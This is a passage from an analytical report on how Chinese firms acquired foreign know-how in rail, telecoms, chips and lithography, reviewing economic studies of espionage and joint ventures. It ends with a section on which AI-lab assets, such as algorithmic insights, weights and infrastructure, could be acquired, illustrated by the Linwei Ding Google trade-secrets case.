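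AMEC and Naura have not matched foreign toolmakers in all types of etching and deposition equipment. The United States and its allies still restrict exports of advanced etching and deposition tools, and those controls would have little effect if Chinese chipmakers could buy equally good ones at home. Lam Research has long been strong in the hardest jobs, such as etching narrow holes through hundreds of layers of NAND.

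### Why etching moved faster

An etching machine needs pumps, valves, power supplies and ceramic parts. Some are hard to make well, but several companies sell most of them, and for years AMEC and Naura could buy them abroad. A Chinese lithography firm could not buy Zeiss's EUV optics. Immersion machines need lenses almost as specialised, and the domestic institutes that supply the firm grew out of academic research and had little experience of production. Yin and his colleagues could bring most of the etching knowledge they needed with them, but a group of former ASML engineers would still lack what the engineers at Zeiss and Trumpf know.

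Testing matters at least as much. A chipmaker uses many etching machines on many different steps, so it can try a new one on an undemanding step and move it to harder ones as it improves. If the machine performs badly, the factory can go back to the old one without changing much else. Lithography also has easier layers, but every machine has to align its pattern with those that other machines printed below it, and a small error can ruin the wafer. An immersion lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars. Speaking about Chinese lithography tools in 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factories.

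By contrast, Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep EUV development going, and a TSMC director described the two companies' engineers as "one team". Chinese chipmakers could have helped SMEE in the same way, but as long as they could buy from ASML, using a worse machine would only have lowered their yield. They also have less experience than TSMC had, so their engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a defect. SMIC in particular has more orders than it can fill, so using wafers for testing leaves it with fewer to sell.

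Export controls have changed these incentives, though they helped the etching and deposition firms first. SMIC's repeated patterning and YMTC's stacked layers both need a great deal of etching and deposition, so the ban on the best lithography machines increased demand for tools that AMEC and Naura already knew how to make. Chinese lithography firms now have a similar chance, because SMIC cannot freely buy new immersion machines from ASML, and chipmakers adding capacity must buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The AI Futures Project thinks SMIC using many domestic machines in regular production would be a much better sign of progress than another announced breakthrough.

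## What statistical studies find about stolen and transferred technology

No one can observe how long SMIC would have taken without Liang Mong-Song, or Hytera without Motorola's code. Economists instead estimate the effect of foreign know-how by comparing many firms or industries, only some of which received it. Lin and colleagues did this with rail patents, and others with spying and joint ventures. Most of these studies find that recipients gained, but by much less than they needed to reach the frontier.

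### East Germany's informants

The best data on industrial espionage come from the Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, which kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the spying was worth.

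In an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched the reports to industries using the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "metallurgy", "microcomputer" and "IBM". They were able to assign 55% of these keywords to at least one of 16 industries. A report counted towards an industry if any of its keywords was assigned to that industry. About 100,000 reports concerned computers, electronics and office machines, three times as many as concerned chemicals, the next most common target.

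For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then estimated an equation of this form:

change in the productivity gap with West Germany = effect × earlier inflow of information + adjustments for each side's own research and the initial gap

In the draft, an inflow one standard deviation larger narrowed the gap by 6.9 log points, or roughly 7%. According to the published article, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. For example, an industry at 40% of the West German level would have been at about 35%. The draft's overall estimate on the same measure is only 2 or 3%. Both versions show a gain, but its size depends heavily on the method.

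Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had simply collected more from industries that were about to catch up anyway. They reran the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants as a source of chance variation. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects. The spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if the secrets went only to the East.

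A few high-quality reports produced most of the benefit. Industries already close to the West German level gained most, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. Electronics received the most information but stayed far behind. The draft puts the sector's productivity gap at 416% in 1989 and estimates that it would have been 562% without espionage.

In 1986 the East German optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered manufacturing information and a sample. But a Western embargo made it hard for the country to buy advanced equipment. According to OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis thinks industrial espionage stopped producing progress when East Germany turned to advanced computing.

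East German industries that received more secrets also applied for fewer patents, which suggests that spying displaced the country's own research. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

The productivity figures are the main weakness. East Germany had a planned economy with artificial prices, and a statistician later had to convert its output into euros. The country also had almost no foreign investment or other lawful access to Western know-how. Chinese firms could often license a technology or hire someone who understood it, so stealing it may have gained them less than it gained East Germany, although those hires could also have made stolen files more useful.

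### Thefts from American companies

No researcher has a comparable database for China, so studies of Chinese espionage have to start from the cases that came to light. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, draft of December 2025) covers 164 attempts to steal commercial secrets from American firms, collected from court filings, government announcements, news reports and lists compiled by others. China was the intended beneficiary in 129 of the cases, and in 126 the thief delivered the information. The information was not always technology. A manager at an irrigation company, for example, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor.

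Kao and Tadepalli compared listed companies that were victims of theft with other firms in the same industry, before and after each theft began. The two groups had been on similar paths before the thefts, but the victims' revenue and research spending then fell by roughly 40% within five years relative to the other firms. The losses lasted for up to a decade.

Because 38 of the attempts failed, the study can also compare firms that lost secrets with firms that kept them. A technical director at the paint maker Valspar, for instance, copied secrets to take to a new employer in Shanghai but was arrested before he could hand them over. Firms that kept their secrets suffered no comparable decline. This suggests that losing the secrets caused the damage, if the two groups were otherwise alike. They may not have been, since a company that catches a thief in time may also be better run. For research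 spending, the data were also too noisy to distinguish the two groups reliably.

Much of Nortel's decline after the hack had other causes, so such a comparison could easily mislead if many of the victims in the study had similar troubles.

The results for whole industries are harder to believe. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over ten years, which is a lot to attribute to thefts from a few firms, even large ones. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain, yet they rose where the thefts had failed. The trade figures more likely reflect other changes in those industries than the effects of the thefts.

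Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 cases to a suspect company with listed shares, too few to measure what the recipients gained, so their study is better evidence of harm to the victims than of benefit to the thieves. The victims' revenue losses were largest in industries that spent relatively little on research, perhaps because technology in faster-moving industries soon goes out of date anyway.

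### Technology in return for market access

Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott studied China's practice of demanding technology from foreign firms that wanted to sell there. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott 2015) summarises their work for general readers. The three built a model of the world economy in which a firm can use the same design in many countries, but some countries demand a share of it in return for entry. Firms invest less where the share demanded is larger, so the three used actual foreign investment in China to infer how large a share firms must have been handing over.

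The model implies that by 2010 more than half of the technology Chinese firms owned had come from foreign firms. It also implies that advanced countries had about 5% less technical knowledge than they would have had without the policy, because firms that expect to give technology away invest less in creating it.

The "more than half" figure is the amount of transfer required for the model to reproduce the investment figures, not a direct count. The model also treats the right to use a design as technology, but the Chinese train factories had the right to build trains that they did not yet know how to redesign.

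The evidence on patents is more direct. When a Chinese and a foreign firm jointly owned a patent in China, the Chinese firm's name almost never appeared on a foreign patent for the same invention. General Motors' partner SAIC, for example, shared the rights to make certain cars in China but could not use them to sell the same cars in the United States. Kawasaki said its train technology came with a similar restriction.

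Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, asked whether the United States should have stopped its companies from setting up joint ventures in China. An American firm setting up a joint venture considers the risk to its own future profits but not to other American firms. Using data on manufacturers from 1998 to 2013, they found that in industries with more foreign investment in China, Chinese firms grew faster, while firms in the United States had lower sales, employment, investment and innovation.

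They then simulated a ban on American joint ventures. A ban starting in 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2%, measured as a permanent increase in consumption, and lowered China's by 10.3%. A ban starting in 2025 would make Americans worse off, because Chinese firms have less left to learn and the lost business would outweigh the benefit of the protection.

But the model includes only two countries. If American firms had stayed away after 1999, European and Japanese firms would surely have taken some of their place, as the rivalry among the foreign train makers suggests. The ban would therefore have hurt China less than the model implies.

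### What the Chinese partners learned

Researchers can study car making more closely because they can compare the cars themselves. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) uses J.D. Power's data on faults and drivers' ratings for nearly all models made in China from 2001 to 2014. Over that period, the fault rate of Chinese brands fell by more than 75%. It was 65% higher than the joint ventures' rate in 2001 and 33% higher in 2014.

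To measure how much the joint ventures contributed, the study tested whether a Chinese firm's own cars had the same strengths as its foreign partner's. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's with First Auto Works made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge spread within these partnerships, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively strong engines, and First Auto Works' own cars should have had relatively good fuel economy. The study compared each car's strengths with its own weaknesses, so a firm that was good at everything would not distort the result.

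Partners' cars did resemble each other in this way, but ownership ties explained only 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own models. The resemblance grew as the joint venture produced more cars. It was stronger where workers moved between the firms or the firms shared suppliers, according to a 2024 draft of the study.

The 8.3% leaves out anything that Chinese firms without a foreign partner learned equally well. A similar study of telephone switches would have had a serious omission, since it would have left out what Huawei gained by hiring engineers from Shanghai Bell. The car result is therefore a good estimate of the advantage of having a foreign partner, but not of everything that foreign car makers taught the Chinese industry.

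*International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) compares the Chinese partners in manufacturing joint ventures with other Chinese firms, before and after each venture began, from 1998 to 2007. In a version revised in 2023, productivity at the partner firms rose by 7.3% and patent applications by about 6%. The productivity estimate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%. A method that allows for ventures starting in different years gave an estimate of 15%.

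Chinese firms outside the ventures also gained. They were more productive in industries where joint ventures had a larger share of sales, and this effect grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and dropped many of its joint-venture requirements. Jiang and colleagues think foreign firms became more willing to share technology once they felt better protected. If so, forcing foreign firms to share technology was not always the best way to obtain it.

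### What the studies cannot see

Undetected theft could distort the results in either direction. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 report from the security firm McAfee, which claimed that hackers had broken into all of the world's 2,000 largest companies, though some didn't know it yet. McAfee sold protection against hackers, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But if the claim is even partly true, some firms in the comparison group were also victims, which would make theft look less harmful than it is. The thefts that become public may also be unusually serious, which would make the typical theft look more harmful than it is. We don't know which error is larger. Research using the Stasi's own records avoids this problem, but it covers only East Germany.

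Thieves and investors also choose their targets carefully. In more than half of Kao and Tadepalli's cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its industry, and market leaders often lose ground even without a theft. Foreign investors preferred Chinese partners that were already more productive and inventive than other firms. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they could observe.

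Most of the studies also measure outcomes that fall well short of parity. A firm can file more patents without making a competitive product, as the small adaptations patented by the train factories show. Jiang and colleagues had to calculate productivity from revenue, so a firm that raised its prices could appear more productive. The fault rates in the car study come closest to measuring what a buyer would notice, and by that measure Chinese brands were still behind in 2014.

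### How large and how lasting the gains are

The typical gain to a recipient seems to be modest. A 7% or even 15% rise in productivity is valuable, but it would still leave a firm with half the leader's productivity far behind. These are averages, though, and a few recipients may have gained far more. Most of the benefit to East Germany came from a small number of reports, and Hytera owed its digital radios to one competitor's files. The studies are a reason to doubt that theft or joint ventures usually produce parity, but they can't rule out that a single theft explains a particular company's success.

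The gains also take time. The car makers absorbed their partners' strengths over years, and among joint-venture partners generally, the effects on productivity peaked somewhat earlier than those on patents. The damage to victims of espionage took about five years to reach its full size.

Less is known about how long a recipient's advantage lasts. The ten-year losses in Kao and Tadepalli's study are those of the victims, and none of these studies follows recipients after they lose access to foreign know-how. East Germany had a steady supply of secrets for two decades and was still far behind at the end. Because spying had also displaced some of its own research, the country would probably have fallen further behind if the supply had stopped.

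## What separates the cases that reached parity from those that did not

The averages in those studies hide exceptional firms, such as those that reached parity. Comparing whole industries is cruder than comparing thousands of companies, but it examines parity itself rather than patents or productivity.

The table scores seven industries on six conditions that could help a firm turn foreign know-how into competitive products. A score of 2 means the condition favoured the Chinese firms while they were trying to catch up, 1 means it was mixed, and 0 means it worked against them. For example, a slow-moving technological frontier scores 2, as does having only a few suppliers whose parts must work together.

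| Industry | Control of home market | Foreign tools and parts | Prior engineering base | Slow frontier | Few interdependent suppliers | Quick feedback | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Parity, with few sales in rich countries |
| Switches | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Parity by about 2000 |
| Mobile networks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Parity |
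| Logic chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Four or five years behind at each node reached |
| Memory chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | NAND close to the frontier, DRAM several years behind |
| Etching | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Competitive, except in the hardest jobs |
| Lithography | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Immersion roughly 15 years behind, no working EUV machine |

Some of the scores are debatable. Memory wafers spend about as long in the factory as logic wafers, but memory gets a 1 for feedback because every failing cell has an address, which helps engineers find the fault. Etching gets a 2 for its engineering base because AMEC's founders brought their expertise from California.

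Adding up the rows gives rail 10 points out of 12, switches and mobile networks 9, etching 8, memory 4, logic 3 and lithography 2. This is close to the order in which the industries succeeded, but the ranking deserves some suspicion because anyone filling in the table today knows how each case turned out, and the total weights all six conditions equally. The cases that don't fit the ranking are more informative.

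### Where each factor fails

Control of the home market helped the train factories, but it is a poor explanation for China's success in mobile networks. China issued no 3G licences until 2009, so Huawei had to win its first 3G customers abroad, against established rivals.

Access to foreign tools and parts is weakest as an explanation for logic chips. SMIC could buy most of the machines it needed for 28 nm and was still four years late. Fujian Jinhua, by contrast, had a nearly finished factory when it lost its American toolmakers, and it was delayed by more than five years. A chipmaker evidently needs foreign tools, but having them doesn't guarantee that it will keep up.

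A prior engineering base was not enough to ensure success in switches. Great Dragon collapsed even though experienced computer builders had designed its switch, whereas Huawei built its expertise after starting as an importer.

Lithography does not fit the pattern that slower-moving technologies are easier to catch up with. An older ASML immersion machine is still good enough for 7 nm chips, so the target has barely moved, but SMEE has been working on lithography since 2002 without reaching it. NAND memory advances much faster, and YMTC has almost caught up.

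The number of interdependent suppliers explains memory chips least well. YMTC and CXMT depend on much the same long chain of toolmakers as SMIC. But a memory maker can buy from that chain, whereas a Chinese lithography firm has to find or create substitutes for Zeiss and Trumpf. Needing many suppliers seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when the newcomer has to replace them.

Rail caught up despite slow feedback. It takes years to prove that brakes and signals are safe, and the Wenzhou crash showed the danger of cutting that testing short.

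Access to parts and quick feedback best match the outcomes, and they probably work together. A firm that can buy what it cannot yet make has a complete product to test, and with quick results its engineers can see which part to improve next. AMEC had both advantages and the lithography firms had neither. Hiring the right people is not enough. Former ASML engineers were essential to the Shenzhen EUV project, but its machine has not produced a working chip.

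### Coerced and stolen know-how

ITIF argues that China caught up by taking other companies' know-how. In its account, the state extracted technology in exchange for market access, theft supplied more, and subsidised Chinese firms used what they got to displace the companies that had developed it. Rail is the best evidence for this view, because the contracts saved the train factories years of work. Hytera, which isn't in the table, is even better evidence that stolen files can give a company a product it had failed to develop.

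The firms that acquired the most know-how are not nearest the frontier, so acquisition did not decide the outcome. SMIC hired heavily from TSMC and lost a trial over trade secrets central to its business, while the documented copying at Huawei mostly concerned products peripheral to its business. Shanghai Bell received a complete switch and the technology for the switch's chips, but Huawei overtook it.

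Acquiring documents alone has worked especially poorly. In addition to Qimonda's documents, CXMT needed people from Qimonda and years of subsidised losses. Any Micron secrets in Jinhua's process were of little use once its equipment suppliers had left.

ITIF's own work on chips fits poorly with the idea that acquisition explains success. In 2024 Ezell estimated that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips, even after decades of transfers and hiring. The charge of coercion could still be entirely right, because whether China broke its trade commitments depends on how it got the technology, regardless of how much it then achieved with it.

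### Domestic innovation

*If Tech Transfers Didn't Build China's Chip Industry, What Did?*, by the economist Yin Li, starts with China's failed early attempts to trade market access for chip technology. The main beneficiaries were two state-owned firms and four joint ventures, and none became globally competitive. Foreign partners had little reason to teach a future rival the most important know-how. The government also chose unsuitable recipients. Under Project 908, it told a maker of simple consumer-electronics components to produce advanced communication chips. Li writes that such mismatches often led Chinese managers to leave practical control to the foreign partner.

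Li credits later progress to indigenous innovation, in which firms combine foreign and Chinese knowledge to solve problems for the local market. Li and Feng use this idea to compare Huawei with SMIC. They stress continuous learning within the company and managers' freedom to choose investments. Li and Lazonick add that managers need the knowledge to choose well and a personal interest in the result, and that funding must last until the product sells.

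SMIC and Huawei differed most in how much they spent relative to their rivals. Li reports that SMIC's capital spending averaged $700 million a year from 2005 to 2013, while TSMC's rose from $2 billion to $10 billion. That gap is a good explanation of why SMIC fell behind after a promising start, when it was briefly the world's third-largest contract chipmaker. Huawei, by contrast, eventually outspent Ericsson on research.

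This explanation fits what happened next less well. The government launched a national chip investment fund in 2014, which by Li's account had invested more than 100 billion yuan in the industry by 2018. But SMIC was still as far behind TSMC at 14 nm as it had been at 28 nm. The money may have needed more time to take effect, or SMIC may have lacked experience that money couldn't buy.

Rail is a bigger problem for the argument about managers' freedom, because the railway ministry made the main decisions for the train factories, which had very little autonomy in 2004. Li and Lazonick partly answer this by arguing that China kept infrastructure in state hands but gave companies more freedom where technology changes quickly. A ministry that could plan a decade of train development would have struggled to plan even Huawei's next three products.

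The idea of indigenous innovation is also hard to test. It includes improving technology learned from abroad, so almost any Chinese success counts as an example. Li and Feng call both Huawei and SMIC remarkable achievements, although they put SMIC at least five to seven years behind TSMC.

### Growing complexity

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China has not Caught up yet* is about weapons, but it contains the most developed theory of why imitation has become harder. They argue that an imitator gains on the innovator only if it can fairly easily build or buy the capabilities needed to use foreign know-how, and the know-how spreads before the weapon is obsolete.

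Both conditions held in the early twentieth century. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Manufacturing skills also transferred easily between industries, and during the First World War car makers began making aircraft and tanks.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways in which parts can conflict grows much faster than the number of parts. Among n parts there are

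n × (n − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but the designers have to find the ones that do. Much of what they learn in the process is tacit, and it is specific to that kind of machine. Laboratories and skills from civilian industry therefore help an imitator much less than they once did.

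One of the Gillis' examples resembles Jinhua's case. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviets later bought suitable machines from Japan's Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

The Gillis' main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on the relevant kind of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, but that its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests. The objection the Gillis heard most often was that a determined enough state will find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a very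 long time to learn, however much a country wants them.

Political scientists were less convinced by the theory than engineers were. Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the theory in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published it.

Later judgements of Chinese aircraft are mixed. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis found that China treats advanced technology as the basis of American stealth. The analysis puts more weight on how American forces combine stealth with the rest of their air operations, which an imitator would not learn by studying an aircraft. The Royal Australian Air Force points to two next-generation Chinese aircraft programmes and concludes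 that China now leads innovation instead of following. Both could be right, because China could design original aircraft without using them as well as the Americans use theirs.

Of the cases in the table, lithography fits the complexity theory very well, because the know-how behind an EUV machine is spread across several companies. YMTC's success in memory and AMEC's in etching count against any simple claim that chips are too complex to copy.

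The Gillis were writing about weapons, so neither case refutes them. A chipmaker can buy machines whose makers have already dealt with much of the complexity, which isn't an option for a country trying to copy the F-22. But that makes the complexity of the product less important than whether anyone will sell the difficult parts. The theory also allows for slow success, such as a Chinese EUV machine in 2040, because the Gillis say imitation has become much harder, not impossible.

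### The length of technology cycles

Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, focuses on a technology's cycle time, meaning how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. He estimates this from the age of the patents that new patents cite. Where the cycle is short, an established firm's older knowledge soon loses its value, so a newcomer has less to learn before it can compete. Lee recommends that countries trying to catch up invest in such fields and find their own path there. According to *Schumpeterian Analysis of Catch-up and Post-Catchup in Korean Capitalism*, Korea and Taiwan have tended to specialise in short-cycle technologies since the mid-1980s, while the major advanced countries specialise in longer-cycle ones.

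The speed of technological change does not consistently explain which industries reached parity. Each new generation of mobile networks gave Huawei a new chance to catch up with Ericsson and Nokia. But rail technology changed slowly, which helped Chinese engineers, and SMIC is still behind in logic chips, where technology changes fast.

*Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* (Rho, Lee and Kim, 2015) adds two conditions to explain the case of chips. Chip innovation is frequent but highly cumulative, so a newcomer cannot skip earlier advances. Standard chips also sell in a single integrated market, without a low-priced segment like the rural exchange market where Huawei started.

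That was a fair account of the industry in 2015, but CXMT's entry into memory chips has since undermined part of it. Memory chips are about as standardised as chips get, yet CXMT was able to enter the market because the city of Hefei was willing to cover its losses while it learned. Hefei's money supported CXMT much as the rural market had supported Huawei, but at far greater public expense.

Lee, Gao and Li (2017) compared four Chinese sectors in *Industrial catch-up in China* and concluded that following the leader's path does not bring ultimate success, and that catching up depends more on domestic firms than on foreign investment. In *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, Lee (2019) argues that latecomers may be able to skip older technology and invest early in what comes next. YMTC and SMIC fit this argument, since YMTC found its own path by bonding two wafers, while SMIC has followed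 TSMC from node to node without getting closer. But the train factories followed foreign designs for years before they produced their own, and CXMT has built a large business on the same basic cell as everyone else. Leapfrogging seems to explain how a firm takes the lead better than how it reaches parity.

### An outside check

Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* reviews the industrial plan China announced in 2015. The research firm prepared the report for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, but its verdicts on individual sectors do not consistently favor either side.

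The outcomes closely match the last column of the table. High-speed rail had basically achieved self-sufficiency and technological leadership before the plan began. In telecom equipment, 44% of foreign firms said they faced Chinese competitors that could match or beat their products at a similar or lower price, the highest share of any sector in the plan. Huawei alone had 35% of the world market for 4G and 5G base stations in 2024. Chinese memory chips were advancing quickly from a low base and met 10 to 15% of the country's demand in 2022. In chips generally, half of the foreign firms Rhodium surveyed expected their Chinese competitors to need more than ten years to catch up.

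Rhodium is more positive about China's rail components than Fu was in 2021. It lists brakes among the technologies that China has now mastered, and reports that two Chinese firms hold 42% and 20% of the brake pad market, whereas a German company used to hold over 70% for an earlier type of train. Pads are only one part of a braking system, but they must withstand the heat of an emergency stop. A Chinese company also has more than 90% of the market for core signalling equipment on lines faster than 300 km/h, but the Fuxing train still relies on some Japanese bearings.

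Rhodium also finds that Chinese firms gained most in industries with at least one of three features: a need for a great deal of capital, a very large and often state-supported home market, or no established global leader. Electric cars had all three. Chinese companies held almost 52% of the domestic electric car market in 2023, while foreign companies still held around 60% of the Chinese petrol car market in 2024. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, because both technologies belong to the same industry and only petrol cars had entrenched leaders, but the state also subsidised electric cars far more heavily.

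But Rhodium's features do not separate the seven industries very well. Chinese firms caught up in trains and telephone switches despite strong established leaders. SMIC is still behind in logic chips, even though they need enormous capital and have a huge Chinese market. Industrial robots are another counterexample. China subsidises their purchase more than any other country does, yet six leading Chinese manufacturers together earned only 15% as much as the Swiss company ABB in 2023. Rhodium attributes this to the strength of the foreign leaders and the difficulty of the technology. Chinese robot makers reportedly outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, so a large market may take a long time to help.

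Pressure on foreign companies often brought factories to China without transferring the know-how to Chinese firms. Rhodium estimates that South Korean firms own around 62% of China's memory-chip production. Those factories reduce imports, but they are not evidence that a Chinese firm has learned to make memory chips.

### What seven cases cannot settle

With only seven industries and six factors, almost any explanation fits if one exception is allowed. The factors also tend to occur together. Lithography has many specialised suppliers, its best parts are not for sale, and its trials are slow and expensive, so it is impossible to tell from its failure which of these matters most. The industries are not independent either. Huawei's engineering base in mobile networks came from its success in switches, and part of SMIC's lag comes from the lag in lithography, which is therefore counted twice.

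Comparisons within an industry are more convincing because more of the other conditions are the same. CXMT and Jinhua both set out to make DRAM in 2016 with state money, but only Jinhua lost its foreign equipment suppliers in 2018. When American sanctions cut Huawei off from advanced chips, its phone business suffered far more than its network business, which depended less on the newest chips. Both comparisons suggest that foreign tools and parts were important, but there were other differences too. CXMT had Qimonda's technology, and Huawei's phone business also shrank because the company sold its cheaper phone brand.

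Rail is the clearest success, but it is a poor guide to what stolen know-how can do, because foreign train makers trained the Chinese engineers under agreements they may have had little choice about signing. Even Hytera, the strongest example of what theft can achieve, had hired some engineers from the company it stole from.

Several of the outcomes are also provisional. In 2015, before YMTC and CXMT existed, Rho and colleagues reasonably described the whole Chinese chip industry as a limited success. Ten years later, Rhodium wrote that nobody in China produced immersion lithography machines, but by July 2026 chipmakers were testing the first Chinese ones. If SMIC is using such machines in regular production by the early 2030s, it will seem more accurate to say that converting know-how in lithography took 30 years than that it failed.

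## What Chinese AI developers can acquire, and how

An AI model is mostly software, so it is easier to copy than a train or an etching machine. To make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a developer runs a huge amount of text through a network of numbers and adjusts them until the network predicts the text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The work can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. The leading American labs usually keep them private, so customers send questions over the internet and see only the answers.

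A Chinese developer could acquire five quite different things from such a lab.

| Asset | How codified it is | How it travels | How long it gives an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | Anything from one sentence to a large body of code, plus some tacit skill | Code, documents, talk and memory | Weeks to years |
| Model weights | Completely | As a file | Months, until better models appear |
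| Model outputs | Completely, but without the method behind them | Through ordinary use of the model | Months, renewable while access lasts |
| Training infrastructure | Largely, apart from the skill of running it | Design files, code and hardware | A few years, or a generation or two of chips |
| Experienced people | Only partly | Hiring and conversation | Years for general skill, less for knowledge of particular projects |

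The lifetimes are rough. An advantage can also end long before the asset stops working, because rivals may find or publish the same thing.

### Insights and weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers an idea and the practical work of implementing it, but excludes model weights, raw data, chips and most knowledge that is already public.

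Some insights concern the main training run, such as the transformer, a network design that relates the words in a passage to one another. Others improve a model afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains it towards the ones they prefer. A lab can also make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable by surrounding it with software that lets it use tools.

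Insights are hard to contain because they usually exist in several places. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. A thief could copy the code or the document, or get an engineer to describe the recipe. A lab also has to share many techniques widely among its staff before they can use them.

Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its own reasoning model four months later.

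Under the rail contracts, Chinese engineers received drawings without the reasons behind them. An AI insight may consist entirely of the reason, which a good engineer can understand immediately. Making it work at full scale is harder. Someone who ran the original experiments knows which settings failed and which apparent improvements disappeared in larger models, but a one-sentence tip doesn't include that knowledge.

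Anyone with a model's weights and the chips to run them can use the model immediately. Weights are also as easy to copy and share as any other file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Experts can work out some of the techniques behind a model from its weights, but the weights don't help much in making the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight can improve every model its holder trains afterwards. For example, a rival that had learned of RLHF before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved each one it went on to build.

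How long such a lead lasts depends on the idea. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab using year-old methods would need nearly three times as much computing power as one using the newest. The transformer, by contrast, is still useful years after its publication, but it doesn't give any lab an advantage because they all have it.

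Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. This is largely Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity. However, a developer that lacked these resources could still sell the recipe to one that had them.

Chinese interest in model weights may be growing. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) noted that Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and had not released it for outsiders to try. China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. But Lohn described China's incentives as mixed. Chinese companies mostly compete by giving away models that are good enough for many uses, while Beijing blocks American AI services and probably fears hidden behaviour in foreign models.

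### The Google files

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was of infrastructure. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files covered:

- Google's own AI processors, called TPUs, and its systems built on graphics chips
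- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer
- a custom network card for moving data quickly between machines

The department's list includes no model weights and no recipe for training a particular model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could copy and adapt Google's designs and build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

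In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had cited his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". But in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

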